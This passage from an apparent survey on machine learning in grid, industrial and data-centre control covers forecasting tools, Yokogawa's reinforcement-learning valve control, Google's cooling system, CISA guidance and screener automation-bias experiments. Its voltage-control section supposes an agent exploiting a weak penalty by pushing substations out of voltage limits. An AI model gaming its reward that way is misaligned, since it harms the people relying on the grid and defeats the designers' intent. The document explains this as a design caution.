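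The battery forecast matters because a battery's power rating doesn't show how long it can supply that power. A 100-megawatt battery with 20 megawatt-hours left can run at full power for only 12 minutes. An operator who counts on it for the evening peak needs to know this hours ahead.

Both tools update hourly and forecast two hours, a day and a week ahead. They average the results of seven kinds of machine-learning model, most based on decision trees, and add a neural network forecast for some extreme weather. Staff consult them on a web page to identify and analyse problems in the market. As described, the tools are advisory, unlike a forecast that feeds directly into dispatch.

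A third tool appears not to be in use yet. ERCOT says at one point that it has deployed machine learning to detect anomalies in market prices, but later says that the tool is still in development and that a rule-based system does the job for now. Early results from the machine learning tool were encouraging.

All the more ambitious uses of machine learning are still only possibilities. It might, for instance, warn operators about weather that tends to make forecasts inaccurate, find the source of unwanted oscillations or speed up the calculations that keep power lines within their limits. The obstacles are mostly practical. Much of ERCOT's data is incomplete, inconsistent or hard to access. Few of its staff have been trained to build such models, and cybersecurity standards restrict its use of cloud computing, where other industries do most of their machine learning.

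### Language models in the control room

Grid control rooms have a lot of text and far too many alarms. According to *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021), a major disturbance can set off hundreds or even thousands of alarms. Operators must also be ready for emergency tasks so rare that they may never perform them in their whole career. A program that could find the right page of the procedures or explain a flood of alarms would be valuable.

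Suppose lightning disconnects a line and 60 alarms follow, about open breakers, low voltages and lost measurements. A language model might summarize them as "Line 12 has tripped; the other alarms are consequences." This would help the operator, unless one alarm reported that a breaker had failed to open. The summary would then omit the most important alarm, and the operator would have no reason to look for it.

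Choi and colleagues, at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, propose a platform called eGridGPT. It combines a language model with other programs, including a digital twin of the grid that can calculate an action's effects. This division of labour is sensible because a language model can suggest moving power from one line to another, but it produces likely text and doesn't solve the equations for the flow of electricity. The digital twin can solve them and show whether the second line would overload. It can't show whether a maintenance crew is working on that line unless someone has entered that information. The researchers call for rigorous testing, validation and human oversight, and warn about invented answers and weak cybersecurity.

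ERCOT is interested in the same uses, and suggests that language models could search manuals and maintenance schedules or recommend emergency measures such as cutting off some customers. Searching a manual is low-risk if the program shows the original page. A recommendation to cut off customers is still advisory, but an operator might have only a minute or two to judge it. ERCOT says that the models' lack of grounding in physics and their variable answers limit their reliability in critical work.

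In July 2025 MIT Technology Review reported that California's grid operator would pilot Genie, a generative AI product from the software company OATI, to help process reports of planned outages. Engineers had been searching these reports for keywords, reading the notes and entering each outage into the software that calculates its effects. The article's headline said that California would "manage power outages with AI", but the pilot was meant to help with this paperwork, not to restore power after a storm.

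The laboratory behind eGridGPT is now the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR). NLR's *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a set of slides from December, lists attitudes that it associates with resilient operation, among them a reluctance to oversimplify and deference to people with specialised knowledge. Both are hard to reconcile with a tool whose main attraction is a short, confident summary. Control room staff are traditionally slow to accept new tools, and Cassiadoro and colleagues say that any such tool must let them take manual control if it fails. With a language model that only gives advice, taking control is easy, and the difficulty is knowing when the advice is wrong. (Experiments with grid operators, described in a later section, have looked at how people handle recommendations from software.)

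### Learned control of voltage and power flows

Some researchers want a model to choose the actions itself. They mostly use reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind the X-62A's dogfighting agents, which the next section explains.

Voltage control is an attractive task for reinforcement learning. Voltages vary across a grid, and operators keep them within limits by adjusting generators, transformers and banks of capacitors. An adjustment in one place affects others, so the best combination isn't obvious. A designer might deduct one point from an agent's score for every megawatt lost as heat in the wires and 100 points for every substation outside its voltage limits. An agent that saved 3 MW by pushing one substation out of range would lose 97 points overall and learn to avoid doing so. If the penalty were only two points, the agent would gain a point and learn to push substations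 out of range, so the scoring needs to be checked as carefully as the agent.

The best-documented Chinese case is in Jiangsu, a province north of Shanghai. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation and Control* (Diao et al., 2020) describes a prototype in the control centre of the province's grid company. The prototype exchanged data with the centre's main computer system every five minutes and, in less than a second, produced a set of adjustments to improve voltages and reduce losses.

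The evidence for the Jiangsu agent's performance came from numerical studies using snapshots of the real grid. In such a study, software takes the measured state of the grid, applies the agent's adjustments in a calculation and checks the resulting voltages. The agent was installed and the data were live, but the voltage improvements were calculated. These results can't show that the agent moved equipment without a dispatcher's approval, or what would have happened over the following hours if it had.

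Several Chinese grids have controlled voltage automatically for many years, using conventional optimisation software that chooses set points and sends them to power stations in a closed loop. An announcement that a grid controls its voltage automatically may therefore describe a system that involves no machine learning. Because this loop already exists, a learned agent could take over the choice of set points with little new equipment. To interpret a report of such an agent, an engineer would need to know whether its output goes to the loop or to a dispatcher's screen.

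China has large language models for the power industry, including Guangming, which State Grid, the country's biggest grid company, announced in December 2024. A model that answers questions about equipment or drafts documents may be useful to a dispatcher, but its launch is not evidence that machine learning controls voltage or dispatch.

Elsewhere, the published work has been mainly in simulation. Cassiadoro and colleagues' survey of control room technology includes HADREC, a project at the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory that applies reinforcement learning to grid emergencies. After a short circuit, for example, stalled air conditioner motors can hold the voltage down, and quickly disconnecting some customers may prevent a wider collapse. In *Adaptive Power System Emergency Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Huang and colleagues (2020) trained an agent to decide how much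 demand to disconnect and when, and tested it on a standard model grid with 39 nodes. Relays on real grids already disconnect customers at fixed thresholds. An agent might cut off fewer people, but it would have to act within seconds, so no operator could approve each decision.

RTE, the French transmission operator, has organised competitions in which agents run a simulated grid for days or weeks at a time. They can reconnect lines, change the connections inside substations and adjust generators, and they lose if the grid collapses. Changing the connections in a substation costs almost nothing and can relieve an overloaded line, but there are too many combinations for an operator to try them all, so the task suits a program that proposes a few options. In a 2021 edition the organisers also scored agents on whether they warned a human operator when they were about to get into difficulty.

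An agent can black out a simulated grid thousands of times while it learns, which no operator could allow on a real grid. The simulator also responds exactly as its equations specify, whereas on a real grid a breaker may stick, a sensor may report an outdated reading, or a crew may be standing next to the line that the agent is about to reconnect.

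## Industrial plants, water and pipelines: monitoring and direct control

Learned models in industry mostly monitor equipment and alert staff when something looks wrong. A few also move valves or change set points on working plants, whereas learned agents for electricity grids have operated mainly in simulators.

### Learning what is normal

Most monitoring relies on anomaly detection, in which a model learns from records of normal operation and flags unusual readings. This suits industry because serious faults are rare. A plant may have ten years of data from a healthy pump and none from the failure its engineers fear, so they can't train a model to recognise that failure directly.

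A simple alarm checks each sensor against its own limits and can miss a fault that shows only in the relationship between two sensors. Suppose a pump's flow and motor current normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. Today the flow is 1.5 standard deviations above average (a standard deviation measures how much a reading usually varies), and the current is 1.5 below. Neither reading is remarkable by itself. To judge the combination, software can calculate its distance from normal, $D$:

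$$D^2 = \frac{z_1^2 - 2\rho z_1 z_2 + z_2^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

Here $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the two readings, in standard deviations from their averages, and $\rho$ is the correlation. If both readings were 1.5 above average, $D$ would be about 1.5. If one were 1.5 above and the other 1.5 below, $D$ would be 6.7, so an alarm set at 4 would sound only in the second case. The software learns the averages, the usual variation and the correlation from the plant's records. A neural network can do the same for hundreds of sensors. One common type compresses the readings into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct the readings from them. A poor reconstruction means the pattern is unfamiliar.

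An unfamiliar pattern isn't necessarily dangerous. Cleaning a tank or switching to a new raw material can also trigger the alarm. And if a pump was already wearing out when engineers collected the training data, the model will treat its wear as normal.

False alarms also add up on a large site. If software checks 5,000 sensors once a minute and wrongly flags one reading in 100,000, staff will get 72 false alarms a day.

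The same idea works on a plant's computer network. The controllers in a waterworks exchange much the same messages with the same pumps all day, so unusual traffic, such as a laptop suddenly sending commands to a pump, stands out more than it would on an office network. The monitoring tool normally receives a copy of the traffic and alerts security staff to anything suspicious. It could block suspicious messages automatically, but blocking a genuine command to close a valve might do more harm than an intruder would.

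### Pipelines, water and nuclear plants

Pipeline operators commonly look for leaks by comparing what enters a pipe with what leaves it:

$$\text{imbalance} = Q_{in} - Q_{out} - \frac{dV}{dt}$$

$Q_{in}$ and $Q_{out}$ are the flows at the two ends, and $V$ is the amount of liquid in the pipe. Without a leak, the imbalance should be zero, but meters are imprecise. On a pipeline that carries 1,000 cubic metres an hour, the hourly figure might vary randomly by about 5 cubic metres, which would hide a leak of 5 cubic metres an hour. Averaging over several hours divides the random error by the square root of the number of hours. If the operator sets the alarm at three times the averaged error, the leak reaches that level after nine hours, by which time 45 cubic metres have escaped.

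This calculation is conventional automation. A learned model can improve it by predicting how the meters and pressures behave when a pump starts or the oil warms up. If the model halved the random error, the alarm would sound after a little over two hours.

Advisory alarms also depend on staff believing them. On 25 July 2010 an Enbridge oil pipeline broke near Marshall, Michigan. Conventional leak-detection software correctly raised alarms, but control room staff in Edmonton, Canada, attributed them to gaps in the column of oil and restarted the pipeline twice. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that staff took more than 17 hours to recognise the break, and that 81% of the roughly 843,000 gallons spilled came from the two restarts. Someone from a local gas company finally told the control room about the oil.

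Automatic detection had a poor record across American pipelines at that time. InsideClimate News found in federal data that remote sensors detected only about 5% of spills between 2002 and July 2012, while members of the public reported 22%. These figures include many small leaks and are weak evidence about newer models, but they show how much improvement was possible.

Water companies look for burst pipes in a similar way, by comparing the flow into a district with a forecast. In a trial published in 2010, University of Sheffield researchers used a neural network to forecast flow in a British water company's network, and the system raised an alert when the actual flow stayed abnormal for long enough.

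The most detailed public figures come from a small but working water treatment plant that the Singapore University of Technology and Design built for security research. Researchers recorded the plant for 11 days and attacked it 36 times during the last four days, for example by faking a tank reading. In 2017 another team tested how well a neural network could detect the attacks in these recordings. About 98% of the seconds it flagged fell within an attack, and it flagged about 68% of all the seconds during attacks.

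As with threats planted in test bags, the 98% figure depends on how common the attacks were. They took up about 12% of the test period, so the figure implies that the network wrongly flagged about 0.16% of normal seconds, or about 140 seconds a day.

Nuclear engineers adopted monitoring systems that learn from plant data early on. Argonne National Laboratory developed a method that stores past states of a healthy plant, finds the ones most similar to the present and uses them to estimate what each sensor should read. If one sensor departs from its estimate while related sensors match theirs, the sensor itself is probably faulty. SmartSignal sold the method to other industries, and General Electric bought the company in 2011. In a nuclear plant, the output goes to engineers, while a separate protection system shuts the reactor down at fixed limits. News that a nuclear plant uses AI may instead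 refer to a tool like the one California's Diablo Canyon plant announced in 2024, which uses generative AI to help staff search documents.

Some monitoring products are now called "agents", which can suggest more authority than they have. Emerson (2026), an American automation company, announced five for power and water plants in July. One ranks alarms when hundreds arrive together, another looks for signs of wear, and a third explains why a turbine's start-up sequence has stalled. They analyse data and recommend actions "autonomously in the background", in Emerson's words, but operators decide what to do. The products were due to launch in the autumn, according to Automation World's *Emerson Expands Ovation AI Portfolio with New Intelligent Agents*. Emerson claimed that they cut diagnosis time from hours or days to minutes but published no trial results with the announcement.

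### How software learns to control a process

Reinforcement learning trains software to choose actions by trial and error. At each step, the software receives the state of the process, such as levels, temperatures and flows. It takes an action, such as opening a valve by 1%, and then receives a reward, which is a number that scores the result. Over many attempts, it learns to choose actions that increase the total

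$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where $r_0$ is the next reward, $r_1$ the one after it, and $\gamma$ a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Later rewards have to count because a valve opened now may not change the level in a tank for several minutes.

Engineers write the formula for the reward. If they want a steady level and little steam, they might use

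$$r = -\,|L-L^*| - w\,S$$

where $L$ is the level, $L^*$ its target, $S$ the steam used and $w$ the weight they give to saving steam. One action might leave the level 1 point from its target and use 4 tonnes of steam, and another might leave it 3 points away and use 3 tonnes. With $w$ at 1, the first scores −5 and the second −6, so the software learns to prefer the first. With $w$ at 3, the scores are −13 and −12, and it learns to prefer the second. As with the penalties in grid voltage control, the result depends on the weight that people choose.

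The best-documented industrial example is FKDPP, short for Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming, which the Japanese control-system manufacturer Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed in 2018. The underlying method, dynamic policy programming, stores a preference $\Psi$ for each action $a$ in each state $s$. After an action leads to a new state $s'$, the basic update is

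$$\Psi_{new}(s,a) = \Psi(s,a) + r + \gamma\,\bar\Psi(s') - \bar\Psi(s)$$

The bar means a weighted average over all the actions available in that state. The preference for an action rises if its reward plus the prospects in the new state is better than the average prospects in the old one. The software picks each action with a probability proportional to $e^{\Psi}$. If two actions start with preferences of 0 and their first trials change these to +1 and −1, the chance of picking the better one rises from 50% to 88%. The software still picks the other action 12% of the time, so a single lucky trial can't rule it out.

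The other two words in the name describe shortcuts. A "kernel" measures how similar two states are, which lets the software estimate preferences for a new state from similar ones. "Factorial" means the software splits the choice of action into parts. Ten valves with five possible movements each have almost 10 million combinations, but only 50 individual movements. These shortcuts help explain why FKDPP needs only about 30 learning trials on a simulator in most applications, according to the Chemical Processing article *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, by a Yokogawa vice president.

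### The distillation column at Yokkaichi

Yokogawa's first long trial took place at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, which passed from JSR to ENEOS Materials in April 2022. A distillation column there purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, by using heat to separate it from substances with similar boiling points. The level of liquid in the column affects the quality of the product. Part of the heat comes from steam, which costs money, and part comes from other processes, whose waste heat varies. Rain and changes in air temperature also disturb the column.

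Conventional controllers hadn't managed to balance all this, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, which is why the companies chose this column. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said the companies hadn't wanted to replace conventional control where it already worked, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*.

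The companies introduced the software in stages. FKDPP first learned on a simulator of the plant. Engineers then compared its choices with past and live data, and asked experienced operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. For six months it was an advisory system that proposed valve settings, and operators entered the ones they accepted. After that, the companies connected it directly to the valves.

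The AI controlled the column for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Operators working at their usual pace would have made about 3,400 rounds of adjustments in that time. Yokogawa (2022) reported that all the product met its specifications and that staff basically only had to monitor the column. The run ended because the plant shut down for scheduled maintenance.

The trial then resumed and ran for almost a year, while outside temperatures varied by about 40°C. Yokogawa (2023) announced in March that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted the system. In 2026 Sakura said the system had been in use for more than four years without problems related to the model.

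During this time the software has moved valves unless a person stepped in to stop it. It is a supervised system, as defined earlier, and a learned model makes the decisions.

Although there was no manual takeover during the 35 days, the operators' own account in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* shows that some of them wanted to stop the AI, which the announcements don't mention. A member of the production team received several calls from operators asking whether they could stop it, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't expected. They were technically able to stop it themselves, but evidently some of them didn't feel free to do so without asking. The team also had a reason to leave the software running, because the trial needed at least 30 days of uninterrupted AI control to count as a success. The operators turned out to be worried about unfamiliar behaviour, not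 a fault, and they say they are now comfortable with it.

Yokogawa says the software reduced steam use by 40% compared with manual control. According to a footnote, this refers to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so it is not a 40% cut in the plant's energy use. Since the comparison is with earlier manual operation, a change in the supply of waste heat or in the plant's output could also have contributed.

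In its 2023 announcement, the company also said that the same control model could stay in use after maintenance had changed the plant, and presented this as evidence of robustness. This conflicts with the operators' account that a new, more stable version of the model started in April 2022, after the shutdown. Both could be true if the old version would also have worked, but the long trial would still have mostly tested the new one.

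By the same rule as for aircraft tests, 35 days without a failure show with 95% confidence only that failures occur less than once every 12 days or so. Four years without one show that they occur less than once every 16 months or so. The four-year record is good evidence that the system is reliable enough for daily production, provided that the company's count of problems is complete. It can't show that dangerous failures are as rare as they need to be in a chemical plant.

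All these accounts come from the companies involved or depend on them. Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's coverage, and the claim that this was the first plant of its kind comes from a Yokogawa survey. The Japanese economy ministry subsidised the trial, so an outside body had some interest in the outcome, but the published savings are the companies' figures.

### Several agents at a gas plant

In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced a larger installation at the oil company Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The software controls the removal of the acid gases hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from raw gas. The raw gas flows through a liquid containing amines, chemicals that absorb the acid gases. Steam then heats the liquid to drive these gases out so the plant can reuse the liquid. Circulating more liquid and using more steam makes the gas cleaner but wastes energy once the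 gas is clean enough.

Several FKDPP agents control different parts of this process, and they have to be coordinated because each one changes the conditions for the others. If one reduces the steam, for example, the liquid returns less clean and can absorb less gas. Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator, checked them and introduced them in three phases, section by section, until they controlled the core of the process. It connected them to the plant's existing control system so that the system's safety functions would still apply.

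In the first results, amine and steam use fell by 10% to 15% and electricity use by about 5%. Yokogawa also reported a more stable process and far fewer manual interventions, so operators presumably still intervene at times. These figures come from the companies themselves, which said a detailed evaluation was still under way. Engineer Live's *AI agency* repeats them without an independent measurement.

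The announcement doesn't state what the savings are compared with, and an independent evaluation would need to. It would also need to show how close the gas came to its purity limits, because operators often keep a margin by using more steam than necessary, and a controller can save energy by reducing that margin. If the process is more stable, the smaller margin may be just as safe, but the announcement doesn't give the data to check this.

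According to the trade article, the agents can adapt to situations that weren't part of their training. Yokogawa, the manufacturer, says only that its software can handle such situations "to a certain extent".

### From advice to control in Google's data centres

Like a chemical plant, a data centre must remove heat continuously, using pumps, fans and chillers whose settings affect each other. In 2016 Google and its AI company DeepMind introduced a system that recommended settings. Data centre managers decided whether to apply them, and the cooling systems used about 40% less energy, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018).

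The managers found this advice useful, but applying it took too much effort and supervision. They asked whether the system could achieve similar savings by itself. By 2018 Google had given it direct control in several data centres, according to Gamble and Gao (2018), *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*. Every five minutes the software takes readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how possible actions would affect energy use, and the software selects the combination of actions with the lowest predicted use that meets its safety limits. It sends these actions to the data centre, where the local control system checks and applies them.

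Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms. The software discards any action whose effect it can't predict with enough confidence. It checks the rest against limits set by the operators, and the local control system checks them again. If the cooling violates a limit anyway, control switches automatically and smoothly to a neutral state. Operators can switch the cooling from AI control to conventional rules at any time.

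Google also limited the system to a narrower range of settings than it might have used, accepting smaller savings for greater safety. The improvement over past performance was 12% at first and about 30% after nine months. This is lower than the 40% from the advisory period, but the ranges and possibly the sites were different, so the gap doesn't show that people do better than direct control. Both figures cover only cooling. If cooling took a tenth of a site's electricity, a 30% saving would cut the site's total by 3%.

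It is unclear whether this was reinforcement learning. The published description fits predictive control, in which a model forecasts the results of each option and ordinary optimisation picks the best. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as reinforcement learning because no public primary source confirms that it was. Either way, learned networks determined the settings and no person approved them. But the 2018 description doesn't establish which system controls Google's cooling in 2026, or at how many sites.

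Later work is easier to classify as direct control. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Mankowitz and colleagues, 2022) describes live tests by DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane at two sites. The agent cut energy use by about 9% at a university's cooling plant and 13% in a mixed-use commercial building. It "recommends" set points, in the survey's words, but they go to conventional controllers that follow them, not to a person. If the agent finds no safe action, it returns control to the building's normal program.

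Companies now sell similar systems for the data centres that train AI models. Phaidra (2026), whose co-founder Jim Gao co-wrote Google's 2018 account, announced an agent for liquid cooling in March. When a large computing job starts, thousands of chips heat up within seconds, but a conventional controller responds only after the coolant has warmed, three to five minutes later. Phaidra's agent measures the electricity going into the chips and changes the cooling set point in under ten seconds. In tests on live equipment, it reduced temperature overshoots by 75% to 80% compared with a well-tuned conventional controller. The cloud company CoreWeave plans to extend it across its liquid-cooled computers.

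Testing two controllers on the same kind of equipment is better than comparing one year with the next. But the figures are the vendor's own, and Phaidra's agent had information about electricity use that the conventional controller, as the company describes it, did not. Engineers could write a fixed rule that increases cooling when the chips draw more power. Without a test against such a rule, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from learning and how much from the extra measurement.

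### What limits these controllers

The simplest limit is a permitted range. If engineers allow a valve to be between 30% and 60% open, ordinary code can reject or adjust any command from the learned model that falls outside that range. Engineers can also limit how fast the valve may move. These rules are easy to test, but a series of permitted movements can still be harmful, for example if the controller wears out the valve by constantly moving it back and forth.

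Below the learned model is the plant's ordinary control system. Where the model only chooses set points, as in the cooling tests, conventional controllers still do the second-by-second work and can hold the last safe value if the model stops responding. At Yokkaichi, the model determined the valve positions directly, which gives it more influence. The commands still went through the ordinary control system, with its alarms and interlocks. (An interlock is a fixed rule that blocks an action unless certain conditions are met, such as starting a pump when its tank is empty.)

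Operators can take over from an AI only if they have another way to run the system. Google's operators could hand the cooling back to automatic rules. At Yokkaichi, an operator can stop the AI and return to normal operation, but for this column that meant adjusting two valves by hand every 15 minutes. After four years, fewer people on each shift will have done this recently.

The last barrier is separate safety shutdown equipment, usually called a safety instrumented system, with its own sensors, simple logic and valves. If the pressure in a column passes a fixed limit, whether because of a learned model, a broken pump or a person, the system cuts off the heat without waiting for the controller or an operator. Its valves typically need power to stay open, so a power failure closes them.

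A shutdown system should be separate from the controller because a controller can act wrongly when its measurements are wrong. In March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a distillation tower during start-up. Its level instrument showed less than 10 feet of liquid when the real level was about 158 feet. The tower overflowed, and the resulting explosion killed 15 people. No AI was involved, but a learned controller connected to that instrument would have received the same false reading. A shutdown system with its own level sensor could have stopped the flow into the tower.

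A plant's safety depends on its controller as well as its shutdown equipment. Suppose a controller drives the process past a safe limit once in ten years, and the shutdown system fails once in every 1,000 times it has to act. If the two fail independently, an accident happens on average once in 10,000 years. If a new controller passes the limit once a month, the same shutdown system allows an accident about once in 83 years. Engineers who install a learned controller therefore need to count how often it triggers the shutdown, even if every shutdown so far has worked.

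The calculation also fails if the same problem can disable both the learned controller and the safety system. In 2017, attackers used malware, later named Triton, to get into the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. They appear to have triggered a shutdown by mistake, which led to their discovery. Putting a plant's learned controller and safety system on the same network would give an attacker a route from one to the other.

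Sakura described the principle at Yokkaichi as never making the AI model the only safety barrier. This is sound engineering, but it makes the plant's good safety record limited evidence about the model itself, because the record reflects the combined effect of the model and the other barriers.

### What CISA and its partners advise

In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partners accept that AI may control equipment, but tell operators to limit active control without a human in the loop. CISA's reason is that when a system influences a process directly, problems can escalate before operators notice them. It recommends adding points where a person can intervene, based for example on safety thresholds or readings from a second sensor. NSA, the US intelligence agency that helped write the guidance, asks in its shorter summary (2025) for a human in the loop for "critical decisions".

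Whether Yokkaichi has a human "in the loop" depends on how strictly the term is read. Operators approved every setting for six months. Afterwards they could stop the software, and fixed limits and alarms remained active. This is close to the arrangement CISA describes for active systems, but under a strict reading the human is outside the loop because nobody approves each valve movement.

The guidance is much firmer about language models, which it says "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology because they can invent information. It doesn't rule out using them for other work, such as analysing data that has already left the control network. It also holds people responsible for physical safety whatever tools they use.

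CISA's advice on failsafes resembles what Google and ENEOS Materials did. It says operators should be able to bypass the AI and return to conventional automation or manual control, and should decide in advance how poor the AI's output must be before they do so. They should also test the AI away from the live plant first, and record its actions under a separate identity so that investigators can distinguish them from a person's. For monitoring, CISA prefers that the plant send data out to the model, without giving the model permanent access to the control network. This can work for a leak detector, but an AI that controls equipment needs a way to send commands back into that network.

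CISA's guidance is voluntary. It warns that existing AI standards are mostly for office computing and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards for industrial equipment. Contributors included BP and several security companies, among them Darktrace and Nozomi Networks, which sell monitoring for industrial networks. They gave the agencies access to practical experience, but some of them also profit when plants buy more monitoring.

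CISA also tells buyers to ask suppliers which AI features a product contains and to insist on being able to turn them off. Such features are becoming harder to avoid. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announced that the new version of its main control system, on sale from 19 November 2026, would include AI functions as standard. According to the title, the system includes "AI estimation" and supports "AI control".

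## What human approval adds: experiments with operators

Airports, traffic planners and grid companies often say that a person makes the final decision when they use AI. But a person with that authority may not catch the system's mistakes, and someone who approves whatever appears on the screen only adds a delay. Researchers can measure what people add by making a system fail on purpose and counting how often its operators notice.

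### What a person needs to check a machine

A person checking a machine's answer needs information the machine hasn't already filtered. An officer with the X-ray image can look for a knife the software missed, while an officer at a body scanner has only an outline with a box on it. Even the original image may not be enough. In Baltimore County, the first reviewers looked at the picture of a snack packet and confirmed it as a possible gun.

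The person also needs time to check each alert, and more alerts leave less time for each. At the Cannes film festival, one police officer received an alert about every 30 seconds. If a proper check takes a minute, the officer can properly check at most half of them.

People may be reluctant to overrule an AI even when they have the authority to. The operators at the Yokkaichi chemical plant could stop the AI, but some of them phoned a colleague to ask whether they were allowed to. A local manager may also hesitate to reject a route from the FAA's SMART platform once specialists in Washington have reviewed it.

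The more reliable a machine is, the less practice its supervisor gets at recognising its mistakes. Airports give their security staff practice at spotting threats through threat image projection, which inserts stored X-ray images of weapons and bombs into images of passengers' bags. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2021), the newsletter of a Swiss research centre for security screening, reports that this raises the share of images with a prohibited item to about 2–4%. The airport knows where each fake threat is, so it can also measure how many its staff find.

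### Two opposite mistakes

Automation bias, or accepting a machine's output too readily, typically leads to omission errors, in which the machine fails to flag something and the person relying on it misses it too. The opposite mistake is the cry-wolf effect, where people start to ignore true alarms after many false ones.

Psychologists measure this behaviour in two ways. Compliance is the share of alarms that the operator acts on. Reliance is the share of cases without an alarm in which the operator also reports nothing. Both figures are hard to interpret unless researchers separate the cases in which the machine was right from those in which it was wrong. A screener who clears 95% of unflagged bags may be doing well, since nearly all of them are harmless, but a screener who clears 95% of the unflagged bags that contain bombs is catching almost none of the bombs the machine missed.

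The formula used earlier for bag screening combines both mistakes. If the machine detects a share $d$ of threats, the officer accepts a share $a$ of its true alarms and finds a share $b$ of the threats it misses, the total detection rate is

$$d\,a + (1-d)\,b$$

The cry-wolf effect lowers $a$, and automation bias lowers $b$.

### Screeners and three explosives detectors

Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, tested 122 airport screeners on simulated X-ray images of cabin bags. The images contained guns, knives, complete bombs and "bare" explosives, which have no battery, detonator or wires. An aid drew a red frame around anything that might be explosive, and the screener decided whether the bag needed a search. The researchers compared three versions of the aid, and CASRA gives the results:

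| Simulated aid | Explosives flagged | Harmless bags flagged | Alarms that were real | Alarms screeners acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High detection, many false alarms | 86% | 20% | about 30% | 28% |
| Lower detection, few false alarms | 60% | 5% | about 50% | 48% |
| Switched on for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | about 30% | 32% |

Screeners acted on alarms about as often as the alarms were right. This is a poor strategy unless they can tell which alarms are right. If they had picked 30% of the alarms at random, they would have dismissed 70% of the real ones.

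They did better than that, because they accepted true alarms more often than false ones. But with the first of the aids, they still ignored about half of the true alarms on bare explosives, which look much like any other organic lump. As a result, they found far fewer of these explosives than the 86% that the aid detected. CASRA notes that Hättenschwiler and colleagues found a similar effect in 2018 with scanners that show a bag from only one angle.

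Screeners, however, found 79% to 88% of complete bombs whichever aid they had, including the one that flagged only 21%. They had learned to recognise the wires and detonators, so they could judge for themselves. Experience similarly reduces how much an aid helps. In experiments at two international airports, screeners with less than a year in the job benefited substantially from an aid. Experienced screeners already found complete bombs without it, and it helped them only with bare explosives.

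The screeners' scepticism also had a benefit. They cleared most of the false alarms, so the aid that flagged 20% of harmless bags caused about as many needless searches as the two that flagged 5%.

The cry-wolf effect could be stronger at a real checkpoint. The figures in the table imply that about 9% of the images contained explosives. According to CASRA, the share at a checkpoint is 1% to 2%, even counting fake threats and covert tests. At that rate, only about 4% to 8% of the alarms from the first of the aids would be real. The experiment can't show how often screeners would act on such alarms, but the trend in the table suggests they would do so less often.

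In the newsletter, Hügli recommends telling screeners to send every flagged bag for a search if fewer than half of the alarms are real. In most countries, according to the newsletter, flagged bags already go to a search automatically, so the screener cannot dismiss an explosives alarm. The results suggest that this makes screening safer.

### Bombs inside laptops

Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, made the task harder by hiding bombs, guns and knives inside laptops and other electrical devices. They analysed results from 98 professional screeners in three groups. One group viewed the devices in separate trays without an aid, another viewed them in separate trays with an aid, and the third viewed them inside packed bags with the aid. Each screener had at most 15 seconds per image, a limit many airports use.

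The aid flagged 12 of the 16 bombs and 9% of the harmless images. The screeners' responses to its alarms and misses give the following totals:

| | Devices in separate trays | Devices left in bags |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged bombs that screeners accepted ($a$) | 58% | 46% |
| Unflagged bombs that screeners found ($b$) | 40% | 18% |
| All bombs found, calculated from the formula | 54% | 39% |
| All bombs found if every alarm led to a search | 85% | 80% |

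The aid alone would have found 75% of the bombs. Screeners could overrule it, and their decisions reduced the total to about half. If the airport had instead searched every flagged bag and asked screeners to look for bombs only in the others, the total would have been above 75%, as long as screeners still found the same share of the unflagged bombs. The last row assumes that the search finds the bomb.

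Huegli and colleagues attribute the missed unflagged bombs to over-reliance on the aid, but this explanation is less well supported than the cry-wolf effect. The group without an aid found significantly fewer bombs than the 54% in the first column, so it missed about half or more. Missing 60% of the unflagged bombs is therefore not clear evidence that the aid made anyone less careful. For devices left in bags, an average of 82% of participants missed each unflagged bomb, but the experiment had no unaided group for comparison.

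The study also found no significant link between how much screeners said they trusted the aid and how often they followed it. So an airport can't use a trust questionnaire to find out whether its staff check the alarms.

### An alarm in the wrong place

An aid can also distract people from a threat that it wasn't designed to find. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, analysed results from 99 screeners who used an aid for detecting explosives. The aid gave each screener 80 alarms, of which 48 correctly marked bombs and 32 were wrong. One group's wrong alarms were all on harmless bags, another's were all on bags with a gun or knife elsewhere in the image, and a third group had a mixture.

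Screeners' miss rate for knives was about 8 percentage points higher when some or all of the wrong alarms appeared in bags that had a weapon elsewhere in them. People may stop searching once they have dealt with the marked object. The effect was weaker for guns, which are larger and easier to recognise.

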